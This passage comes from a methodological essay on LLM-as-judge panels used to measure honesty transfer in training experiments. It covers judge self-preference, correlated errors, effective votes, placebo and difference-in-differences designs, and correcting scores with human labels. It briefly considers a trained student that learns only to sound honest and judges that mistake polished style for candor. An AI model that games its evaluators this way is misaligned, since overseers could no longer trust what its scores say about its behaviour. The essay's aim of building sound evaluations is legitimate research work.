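Shared errors explain part of the inflation that remained. Pombal and colleagues looked at the criteria that every model had failed, where any "pass" verdict was a mistake. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, their verdicts would agree no more than chance predicts. But the judges passed some of the same failures, and their agreement was above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure on which 0 means chance) of 0.15 on code and 0.31 on simple instructions.

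### Does judge quality or family diversity do the work?

According to the main text of the same paper, the committee succeeds mostly because its judges are accurate and, to a lesser extent, because they come from different model families. The analysis in the paper's appendix does not support either claim.

For that analysis, the researchers listed all 2,497 possible committees of two to six members from their 12 judges. They then regressed each committee's self-preference on its size, its number of model families and its members' average accuracy. But they calculated a committee's self-preference by averaging its members' individual ratios before any vote, so the figure depends only on which judges are on the committee and doesn't measure how voting affects their bias.

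On code, more accurate committees also had higher ratios. The coefficient for accuracy was +17.6, so a committee whose members were 10 percentage points more accurate had an average ratio about 1.8 higher. GPT-5 probably accounts for much of this, since it was the most accurate judge of code and had the ratio of 20. Each additional family was associated with a ratio 0.014 higher on simple instructions and had no clear effect on code. Testing whether diversity helps would require repeating the regression with the ratio of each committee's combined verdict instead of the average ratio.

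Pombal and colleagues also found that dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most reduced self-preference on IFEval. In an honesty experiment, similar filtering could remove the borderline answers where training has the most effect, and it would keep every answer that the judges all get wrong in the same way.

### The choice of members changes the verdicts

Awuni and colleagues compared several panels with a reference panel that had one judge from each of the four model families they studied. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the reference (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from an otherwise balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. Using only Qwen judges changed 22.1%, and using only Gemma judges changed 58.3%.

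Most of the Gemma figure probably reflects position bias, because Gemma reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The 18.5% figure is measured against another panel of language models, so a changed outcome is not necessarily wrong. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a panel reversed 18 of 100 verdicts, nine in favor of each model, the measured transfer would stay the same.

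Newer models with similar accuracy as judges still differ in how often their mistakes are passing wrong answers rather than failing correct ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mark answers to hard questions with the correct answer in view. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, but the share of their errors that were wrong passes differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between judges. An experimenter should therefore use the same panel for the student and the control, because replacing a judge halfway through could create a difference between the two models that their behavior did not cause.

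### Pulling judges toward a consensus

Besides combining verdicts, a researcher can adjust each judge to agree more with the others. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for judges that compare answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produce an Elo rating for every model, as in chess. A small neural network sets how far each verdict moves the ratings, based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question. The network is trained without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

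Before the adjustment, judges rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from other judges. Afterward, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The average judge's correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new prompts, so the consensus was better than a typical judge.

The narrower range is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network learned to make each judge agree with the others. In the honesty example, a perfect adjustment of this kind would change the three judges' inflation from 9, 3 and 3 points to 5, 5 and 5. Claude would no longer look biased, but the average would still be 5 points too high. The experimenter would also lose the disagreement that could have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that if most judges share a bias, their method may reinforce it.

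### Nine judges, about two votes

The hope behind large panels rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than not and voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the independence assumption with nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

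The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, 100 people had already answered the same question, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a list of ones and zeros, and calculated the correlation between every two lists. The average, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. The number of effective votes is

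$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Nine judges would give nine effective votes if they were uncorrelated and one if they were perfectly correlated. If the average correlation stays at 0.391, adding more judges can't raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. On the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

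The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset (71.8%) and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But the best judge changed from one dataset to the next, and Kohli could identify it only by consulting the human labels. A panel can still be useful to an experimenter without labels, who would otherwise have to guess which judge is best and might choose a bad one.

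Giving more weight to accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. The number of effective votes stayed near two under different prompts and sampling temperatures, and on a test in which judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

Adding more judges did not help either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) assembled 32 judges and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on similar tasks. Choosing judges for their differences worked slightly better. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two that duplicated the others. The replacements ranked 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy, yet the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

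Asking one judge several times is even less effective. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the smallest Qwen3 model one, three and five times on deliberately tricky comparisons, and its accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%, respectively. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. The paper concludes that mixing families is not enough to make errors independent when all the judges receive the same prompt.

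The number of effective votes can be higher than two. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.21 among ten judges, which by the same formula would give about 3.5 effective votes, still far fewer than ten.

### Correlated errors are not the same as favoritism

These studies measured whether judges make mistakes on the same questions. None of them measured family preference or trained a student. Judges can share mistakes without inflating disposition transfer. Suppose every judge wrongly passes the same 20 dishonest answers from the student and the matching 20 from the control. The judges' errors are perfectly correlated, so the panel is no more informative than one judge, but the errors raise both honesty rates equally and create no false transfer.

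Judges can also share a bias even when their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose each of nine judges passes 30% of the control's dishonest answers and 35% of the student's, choosing which ones independently at random. For either model, the judges' errors are uncorrelated, so the panel has nine effective votes. But every judge favors the student, so averaging their verdicts leaves all 3 points of false transfer.

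An experimenter therefore can't convert two effective votes into an amount of inflation. The finding that judges from different developers are not independent still applies, though. If Claude, GPT and Gemini judges all show 20 points of transfer, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

Shared mistakes can also lean in one direction, which is closer to what inflation requires. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, 51% of the confusions came from seeing a contradiction where people did not, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. Judges of honesty might similarly all mistake a confident tone for candor. Voting can't correct a tendency that all the judges share. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a task where judges approved answers too readily and a rule that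 rejected an answer if at least 4 of 14 judges objected. This veto cut the largest error to 2.8%, and a correction fitted to human labels cut it to 1.2%. But a veto makes a panel stricter with all answers, so it removes inflation only if the judges who object are less drawn to the student's style than the other judges are.

### A floor that more judges can't lower

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula that separates what averaging removes from what it leaves. It treats a judge's score for a model as the model's true quality plus two kinds of error. One is a lasting taste for or against that model's text, which the judge applies every time. The other is noise, which differs from one judgment to the next. When $k$ judges score a model and the experimenter averages the results, the variance of the error is

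$$\rho_\beta\,\sigma_\beta^2 + \frac{(1-\rho_\beta)\,\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{k}.$$

Here $\sigma_\beta$ is the typical size of a judge's taste and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the noise. The correlation $\rho_\beta$ measures how similar the judges' tastes are, from 0 for unrelated tastes to 1 for identical ones. As $k$ grows, the fraction shrinks toward zero but the first term does not, so the typical error has a floor of $\sigma_\beta\sqrt{\rho_\beta}$.

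The floor matters most when a researcher picks a winner, because the highest score often belongs to the model that judges overrate most. In Arbuzov's example of 20 equally good models, with $\sigma_\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon = 1$ on the log-odds scale, one judge overstates the winner by 2.09, enough to make a model that deserves 50% appear to deserve 89%. Ten judges with uncorrelated preferences reduce this to 0.66, or an apparent 66%. If their preferences correlate at 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 1.07 (74%), and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.89 (71%). The same inflation would occur if a research group trained 20 versions of an honest student and reported the one its panel scored highest.

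Replacing judges with ones from other families lowers the floor only if the new judges are less alike and don't have much stronger tastes. With $\sigma_\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho_\beta = 0.9$, the floor is 0.47. A more varied panel with stronger tastes ($\sigma_\beta = 0.8$, $\rho_\beta = 0.4$) has a slightly higher floor of 0.51.

All these values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the bias terms from a real panel. The formula also gives the typical size of a shared bias across many models, while an experimenter needs $c$, the amount by which judges favor a particular student over a particular control. Adding questions reduces the noise and adding judges averages out their individual tastes, but neither removes $c$, so a large panel with thousands of questions can give a very precise answer that is still wrong by $c$.

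### What judges from different developers have in common

Judges can share preferences because their developers trained them on similar data. Much of the public internet is available to every large developer. Goel's and Kim's groups both found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

A supposedly unrelated judge may have learned some of Claude's preferences along with its skills if the judge's developer trained it on Claude's outputs. *Preference Leakage* found that judges favored a student model even when it had learned from their text only through an intermediate model. Suppose a model distilled from Claude replaces the Gemini judge in the honesty example and adds 7 points instead of 3. The panel of three then inflates the transfer by 6.3 points, and leaving out Claude lowers this only to 5. The experimenter may never learn why, since many developers don't disclose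 what they trained on.

Models from different developers also seem to share a preference for machine-written text. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of advertisements for the same product, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked which product to choose. Seven of the eight models chose the product with GPT-4's advertisement 79% to 96% of the time. These seven included Llama, Mixtral and Qwen models as well as GPT-4 itself. Human research assistants who compared the same kinds of texts preferred GPT-4's 28% of the time. The human sample was small, and the contrast was much weaker for abstracts of scientific papers, where the assistants also preferred GPT-4's version 60% of the time.

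Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the 21,828 valid choices from a later version of the experiment, which used five models as both writers and choosers. This design helps separate a taste the models share from a model's preference for its own text. On products, every model chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. He measured self-preference as how often models chose their own text over a person's minus how often they chose other models' text, adjusted for how attractive each writer was and how much each chooser favored model-written text in general. Across products, abstracts and film summaries, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

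In the panel arithmetic, $c$ was large here and the gap between $b$ and $c$ was too small to detect, so a mixed panel would have made almost no difference. However, the experiment could have missed a gap of 3 points or less, and it included only one pair of models from the same developer, so it provides little evidence about family preference.

Żatuchin also applied his method to an older study, in which models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one written by a model. The models favored their own passages by 14.8 points, and favored passages from models in the same family by nearly as much. But a model's own passage repeats claims the model would already make, so this preference may come from the content rather than the prose. If the same is true when judges grade honesty, a mixed panel would do more to reduce bias from a judge that agrees with the generator's claims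 than bias from a preference for polished, machine-like writing that the judges share.

If all the judges score machine-written text higher, they inflate the measured disposition transfer only if the student's writing sounds more machine-written than the control's, for example because the control was trained on chats that people wrote. Training the control on unrelated text by Claude would reduce this inflation, but adding more judges with the same bias can't.

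## How can a researcher test whether a panel has worked?

A panel's estimate of disposition transfer can be wrong even when its judges agree and the graded models keep the same ranking with different judges. Researchers often cite either result to defend a panel.

### Why agreement and stable rankings are not enough

Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. In the earlier case, training did nothing and both models answer honestly 40% of the time. If three judges all wrongly pass the same 30% of the control's dishonest answers and the same 45% of the student's, they agree perfectly, but each judge's scores show a false transfer of 9 points.

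Agreement with people is better evidence, but it isn't enough either. Researchers commonly check a judge against a small set of human labels, report an agreement score, and then analyze the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias toward one model becomes statistically significant. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant but false finding, even though the researchers in the scenario had combined several judges and asked two people to rate a random subset.

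Low agreement, on the other hand, can be harmless. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, simulated human and automated graders who disagreed so much that Krippendorff's alpha fell below zero. Most of the disagreement arose because the automated graders were stricter overall. When the researchers removed each grader's average strictness, agreement rose substantially. In a training experiment, a constant difference in strictness largely cancels when the experimenter subtracts the control's score from the student's.

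A stable ranking is even less informative in a training experiment, which may compare only two models. The student ranks above the control whether the transfer is 20 points or 2. Even with more models, a ranking can stay the same despite a real bias. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recomputed their child-safety results with equal weights for the three judges, and again without Claude Opus 4.6, which normally has 70% of the weight. The models kept roughly the same order, although individual judges were significantly more lenient toward their own responses.

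### Building the test

A better test checks the size of the transfer, using several comparisons that detect different errors. These examples use made-up numbers and continue the case in which training had no effect. A Claude judge gives the control an honesty rate of 56% and the student 65%. A GPT judge, which passes only 35% of the student's dishonest answers, gives the control 56% and the student 59%.

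The researcher first saves every transcript, then has all the judges grade the same ones with the same instructions and cutoff. If the models wrote new answers for each judge, differences in the grades would reflect chance differences between the answers as well as differences between the judges.

The researcher should also record every verdict the software fails to read. Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges debate, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program had counted unreadable first verdicts as votes for answer A and kept no record of them, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

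With the transcripts fixed, the researcher can compare the transfer under a related judge with the transfer under an unrelated one. This is a difference-in-differences:

$$\text{DiD} = (R_s - R_c) - (U_s - U_c).$$

Here $R$ is the honesty rate from the related judge and $U$ the rate from the unrelated judge, for the student ($s$) and the control ($c$). In the example, the result is (65 − 56) − (59 − 56) = 6 points. Claude's true inflation is 9 points, but the calculation subtracts the 3 points that GPT also adds. A panel that averaged Claude with two judges like GPT would show 5 points of transfer, all of them false. Because this is only 2 points more than GPT shows, the panel would seem nearly unbiased.

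The difference-in-differences can also be positive when neither judge favors the student. Suppose training raised the share of honest answers by 20 points. A judge that passes 95% of honest answers and 10% of dishonest ones would measure a 17-point rise. A judge that passes 95% of honest answers and 30% of dishonest ones would measure 13. If Claude were the first judge, the difference-in-differences would be 4 points, only because Claude is more accurate.

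A style placebo can reveal some of the bias that judges share. The researcher trains another copy of Qwen on Claude's writing about neutral matters, such as recipes and spreadsheets, in the same amount and format as the honesty conversations. This copy should pick up Claude's style without becoming more honest, so its transfer relative to the control should be zero. If the copy is still honest 40% of the time and the judges treat its prose like the student's, the measured transfer will be 9 points with Claude as judge, 3 with GPT and 5 with the averaged panel. The placebo reveals the 3 points of bias that the difference-in-differences missed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses similar logic, replacing a judge's own losing answer with another model's losing answer.

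The researcher can't simply subtract the placebo's result from the student's, because inflation shrinks as training works better. The leniency that adds 9 points here would add only 3 if training had cut the share of dishonest answers from 60% to 20%. The placebo also can't show whether the panel favors phrases that appear only in the honesty conversations, such as "I should correct what I said earlier". Training on neutral text might also change honesty, as generic chat data seemed to do in one experiment with Qwen models, so the placebo's answers need human labels too.

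The researcher can separate favoritism from accuracy more cleanly by training a second student on another family's examples of the same disposition. Claude and GPT write honest replies to the same situations, and each set trains a separate copy of Qwen. The Claude judge is then related to one student and the GPT judge to the other. If $V(j,g)$ is the honesty rate that judge $j$ gives the student of generator $g$, the average extra favor for a judge's own student is

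$$\frac{[V(\text{Claude},\text{Claude}) - V(\text{GPT},\text{Claude})] + [V(\text{GPT},\text{GPT}) - V(\text{Claude},\text{GPT})]}{2}.$$

Suppose Claude gives its own student 65% and GPT's student 59%, while GPT gives Claude's student 59% and its own 63%. Claude's student scores 6 points higher with Claude as judge than with GPT, and GPT's student scores 4 points higher with GPT than with Claude. The result is the average of these differences, 5 points. General leniency cancels because a judge that adds the same number of points to every score raises one difference and lowers the other equally. Differences in accuracy also cancel if the students are equally honest. If they are not, some of the accuracy problem remains, but it is usually smaller than in the comparison with an untrained control.

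This comparison still misses any bias that raises both students' scores from both judges. It also requires another training run, and the students may learn different ideas of honesty from the two generators even when both generators answer the same questions. Ideally the researcher would train several copies of each student, since chance variation in training can make a single pair differ.

Finally, the researcher draws a random sample of transcripts from each model and scores it with an anchor, such as human labels. The sample must be random because checking only the transcripts on which the judges disagree, though faster, would miss every mistake that all the judges make.

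| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same transcripts for every judge | Chance differences between sets of answers | Which judge is right |
| Related judge against unrelated judge | Extra favor from the related judge | Favor that both share; differences in accuracy can look like favor |
| Style placebo | Favor for the generator's general style, even if every judge has it | Favor for wording or values found only in the honesty examples |
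| Second student from another generator | Favor for one generator's student, mostly separate from accuracy | Favor that both judges give to both students |
| Random sample scored by an anchor | Any error in the panel's transfer, relative to the anchor | Errors that the anchor shares, and effects too small for the sample |

### Putting every grader in one model

Dubois and colleagues show how to estimate many of these comparisons together. Their framework fits one regression to the scores from people and automated graders. For yes-or-no honesty verdicts, with $p$ the probability that a grader marks an answer honest, a version would be

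$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \text{grader} + \text{model} + \text{grader} \times \text{model}.$$

The grader and model terms work as they did in the child-safety regression, and the last term measures whether a particular grader treats a particular model differently. In the paper's simulated example, two automated graders each appeared to favor the model they were developed on. The uncertainty ranges partly overlapped, however, so the researchers say they need more data to draw a firm conclusion.

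The framework is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. It can also treat human and automated graders as two groups, which helps when some people have labeled only a few transcripts. If every grader is a language model, though, any bias they all share is included in the estimate for the model being graded, so the bias looks like honesty.

In a training experiment, the researcher should compare the panel's gap between student and control with the gap that humans find. A nonzero difference between these gaps on the log-odds scale shows that the panel mismeasures transfer, but not why. The lenient judge that measures a gap of 13 points when the true gap is 20 would produce such a difference without favoring either model. The researcher should therefore convert the estimate back to percentage points and check the judge's error rates for each model.

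*Skewed Score* also describes a way to decide whether a difference is small enough to ignore. The researcher chooses a region of practical equivalence around zero and checks whether the whole plausible range of the difference falls inside it. A common choice extends 0.18 in either direction on the log-odds scale. Near a rate of 50%, this is about 4.5 percentage points, which may be too loose for an experiment with a reported transfer of 10 points.

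### How close is close enough?

A panel has worked if its transfer is close enough to the anchor's. The researcher sets a margin before seeing the results, say 3 percentage points, and tests whether

$$-3 < T_{\text{panel}} - T_{\text{anchor}} < 3,$$

where $T$ is the transfer. In the usual version of this equivalence test, the panel passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3.

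An equivalence test is stricter than finding no significant difference. Too few labels produce a wide interval, which may prevent a test for a difference from finding one but makes the panel fail an equivalence test.

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the panel and a human labeler disagree on 15% of transcripts from each model. Give each transcript a score of 1 if the panel passes an answer that the person fails, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if they agree. The student's average score minus the control's is exactly the panel's transfer minus the human transfer. If the two kinds of disagreement are equally common, the variance of each score is 0.15. (In general, it is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average score, a quantity that also appears in the formulas of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.)

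The number of labeled transcripts needed per model is then

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times (0.15 + 0.15)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}850.$$

The 1.645 comes from testing each end of the margin at the 5% level. The 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing both tests when the panel's true inflation is zero. With only 400 labels per model, the smallest margin that the same test could support is

$$2.927 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.30}{400}} \approx 0.08,$$

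or 8 points. In fact, 400 labels could never show equivalence within 3 points under these assumptions. Even if the panel and the human labels gave exactly the same transfer, the 90% interval would run from −4.5 to 4.5.

The required number of labels depends heavily on the disagreement rate.

| Disagreement between panel and human | Labels per model for a 3-point margin | Margin that 400 labels per model support |
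|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 950 | 4.6 points |
| 15% | about 2,850 | 8.0 points |
| 20% | about 3,800 | 9.3 points |

A rate of 15% may be optimistic for questions about behavior. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' child-safety panel disagreed with human labels about 20% of the time, even after the researchers had chosen its weights and cutoff to match such labels.

The calculation also assumes that the panel has no inflation. If it inflates the transfer by 1 point, which is well within the margin, the chance of passing with 2,850 labels per model falls from 80% to about 61%, and restoring it to 80% would take roughly 4,600 labels per model. Having both models answer the same questions can reduce the number of labels needed. If the panel's errors on the two answers to a question have a correlation of 0.3, about 2,000 labeled questions are enough. These figures all treat the human labels as correct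 and the questions as independent, so 50 rewordings of one scenario would not count as 50 questions.

At 2,850 labels for each of two models, a researcher needs 5,700 labels, or about 285 hours of work at three minutes per transcript. The researcher could use the same labels to measure the transfer to within about 2.5 points without any panel. Certifying a panel this precisely makes sense only if the researcher plans to use it again, but its error rates may change with the next student.

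### Correcting the panel with a small set of labels

A researcher with only a few hundred labels can use them to correct the panel's scores instead. Prediction-powered inference does this by estimating how much the panel overstates a model's honesty rate:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j).$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of all transcripts that the panel marks honest, and $m$ is the number of transcripts with human labels. For each of those $m$ transcripts, $\hat{Y}_j$ is the panel's verdict and $Y_j$ is the human label, with 1 for honest and 0 for dishonest.

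In the example where training did nothing, a researcher would find from the labels that the Claude judge overstates the control's honesty by 16 points and the student's by 25. Subtracting these errors gives 40% for both (56 − 16 and 65 − 25), so the false transfer disappears.

The correction works only if the researcher estimates the error separately for each model. Pooling the labels from both models would give an average overstatement of 20.5 points. Subtracting that from both rates would give 35.5% and 44.5%, which look more accurate, but the false transfer would still be 9 points.

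The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same requirement. With the student's own rates, a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.45, it gives (0.65 − 0.45)/(0.95 − 0.45) = 40%, the correct rate. With the control's rates, it increases the false transfer, as in the earlier calculation.

Fiedler shows that using shared error rates can fail badly on real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the Mistral judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Estimating the error rates separately avoided that false conclusion, but the interval, about −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

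Fiedler also tried a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With separate labels for each model, it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. The direction was right, but the estimate was about three times too large and its interval excluded the true value, because a correction can't fully make up for a judge this poor.

Finding no significant difference between a judge's error rates on two models is not enough to justify correcting both models' scores with the same rates. In Fiedler's math results, the judges' quality did not differ significantly between the two models, but the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with their uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when the rates are poor or differ widely.

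The two corrections suit different kinds of labeled data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favors Rogan–Gladen because it remains valid when the labeled set and the test set have different shares of correct answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference generally needs labels from a representative sample. In a training experiment, the random sample of each model's transcripts meets this requirement, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that prediction-powered inference is then more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

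Rogan–Gladen is also unreliable when one kind of answer is rare. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labeled examples of a recommendation from outside the catalog, and three of the dataset's four corrected rates were negative. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) flagged nothing in one batch, which left no signal to correct. Successful honesty training may make dishonest answers rare enough to cause the same problem, and researchers need those answers to measure how lenient the judge is toward the student.

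Some researchers have to use error rates estimated on a different group of texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated its judge's error rates on comparisons involving AI-written reviews, then applied them to pairs of human reviews. The paper calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested. Applying a control's error rates to a student would require a similar assumption, which is doubtful when the experiment tests whether the judge treats the two differently.

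A small set of human labels is more useful for correcting the panel's estimate than for certifying that the panel is fair. If a researcher has 10,000 transcripts per model, labels 400 of each, and finds that the panel disagrees with 15% of the labels, prediction-powered inference would measure the transfer to within about 5.5 points, compared with about 6.8 using the human labels alone. That gain is modest, roughly equivalent to having 600 labels per model instead of 400, but the corrected estimate doesn't depend on the panel being fair.

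With a poor judge, human labels may be more useful on their own than as a correction to the judge's scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than an average of the same number of human labels. Even in the most favorable case, a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges assessed on Chatbot Arena data met the paper's condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. For prediction-powered inference, Arawjo suggests as a rough guide that the squared correlation between human and judge scores should be at least 0.4 for the method to be worthwhile, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use.

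### Five checks without human labels

Some problems are detectable before anyone labels a transcript. Awuni and colleagues recommend five checks for panels that compare answers in pairs:

1. Measure family preference with the column-wise score or an equivalent, not the row-wise one.
2. Keep any family whose models are under test from dominating the panel.
3. Judge every pair in both orders and report how often the verdict reverses.
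4. Record how predictable each answer is to each judge.
5. Report how the results change with the panel's membership, preferably compared with a panel that represents the families equally.

A reversal rate above 50% means that the order of the answers is affecting the judge. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which can't exceed 50%. Gemma's rate of 78.8% is what a judge would produce if it ignored the content and picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

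A judge with a lower reversal rate may still have position bias, because mild position bias and ordinary inconsistency can produce the same number of reversals. The Qwen judge reversed 42.1% of its verdicts, but we can't tell from that figure alone which of the two was responsible.

These checks need some changes for the honesty experiment. Claude judges shouldn't dominate the panel, because the generator is a Claude model, even though the student is a Qwen model. The researcher should record how predictable the student's answers are compared with the control's. A large gap is only a warning, because honest answers might be more predictable for other reasons. When a judge sees one answer at a time, there is no answer order to reverse, but the researcher can reorder the options in the rubric.

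All five checks compare language models with each other or measure their tendencies. A panel could pass every check even if all its judges inflated scores by the same 3 points, so the checks can't replace an anchor.

### How far to trust human labels

People also disagree about which answer is better. Awuni and colleagues kept the work of two labelers, who gave the same verdict on 66.5% of pairs, compared with about 35% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.48). They excluded a third labeler, who had rated nearly every answer with high confidence, left no notes and agreed only slightly with the other two.

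Using only the pairs on which labelers agree makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. The judges matched the human verdicts on 57.1% of the agreed pairs, but on 38.0% of all pairs when the researchers counted each disputed pair as a tie. In an honesty experiment, the disputed transcripts may be the borderline cases that training changed most, so leaving them out could hide much of the inflation.

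Agreement scores can be low even when the labels are good. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha for the three raters averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Most answers were good, so the raters would often have agreed by chance, and alpha discounts chance agreement. A researcher should therefore report the raw agreement as well.

Random errors in human labels can make a good panel look bad. Suppose training raises honesty from 40% to 60%, and people mislabel 10% of both honest and dishonest answers. Their labels give 42% and 58%, a transfer of 16 points. A perfect panel would measure 20 points and appear to inflate the transfer by 4, enough to fail a 3-point margin. Having three people label each transcript triples the work, but if they erred independently, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the false gap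 would shrink to about 1 point.

Adding labelers doesn't fix a bias they share. If people also find polished apologies honest, they will make the same mistake as the judges, and the panel will pass the test. Hiding which model wrote each answer helps only partly, because labelers can still see the style. They should at least not see the panel's verdict. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it.

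The choice of labelers also affects what the anchor measures. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had parents label most of their child-safety responses, but used a clinical psychologist for topics such as mental illness. When a second parent relabeled responses to 30 prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52. The panel's kappa with the human labels was 0.55, so it agreed with people about as well as parents agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that the panel was fair to every model.

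The researcher should define honesty in writing before labeling begins and give the definition to both the human labelers and the judges. If the definition depends on a specific fact, a program can provide a second check alongside the human labels. In the used-car example, it could test whether each ad mentions the gearbox repair. If the panel and the human labelers both report a large gain in honesty but the program finds no increase in disclosure, the student may have learned only to sound honest.
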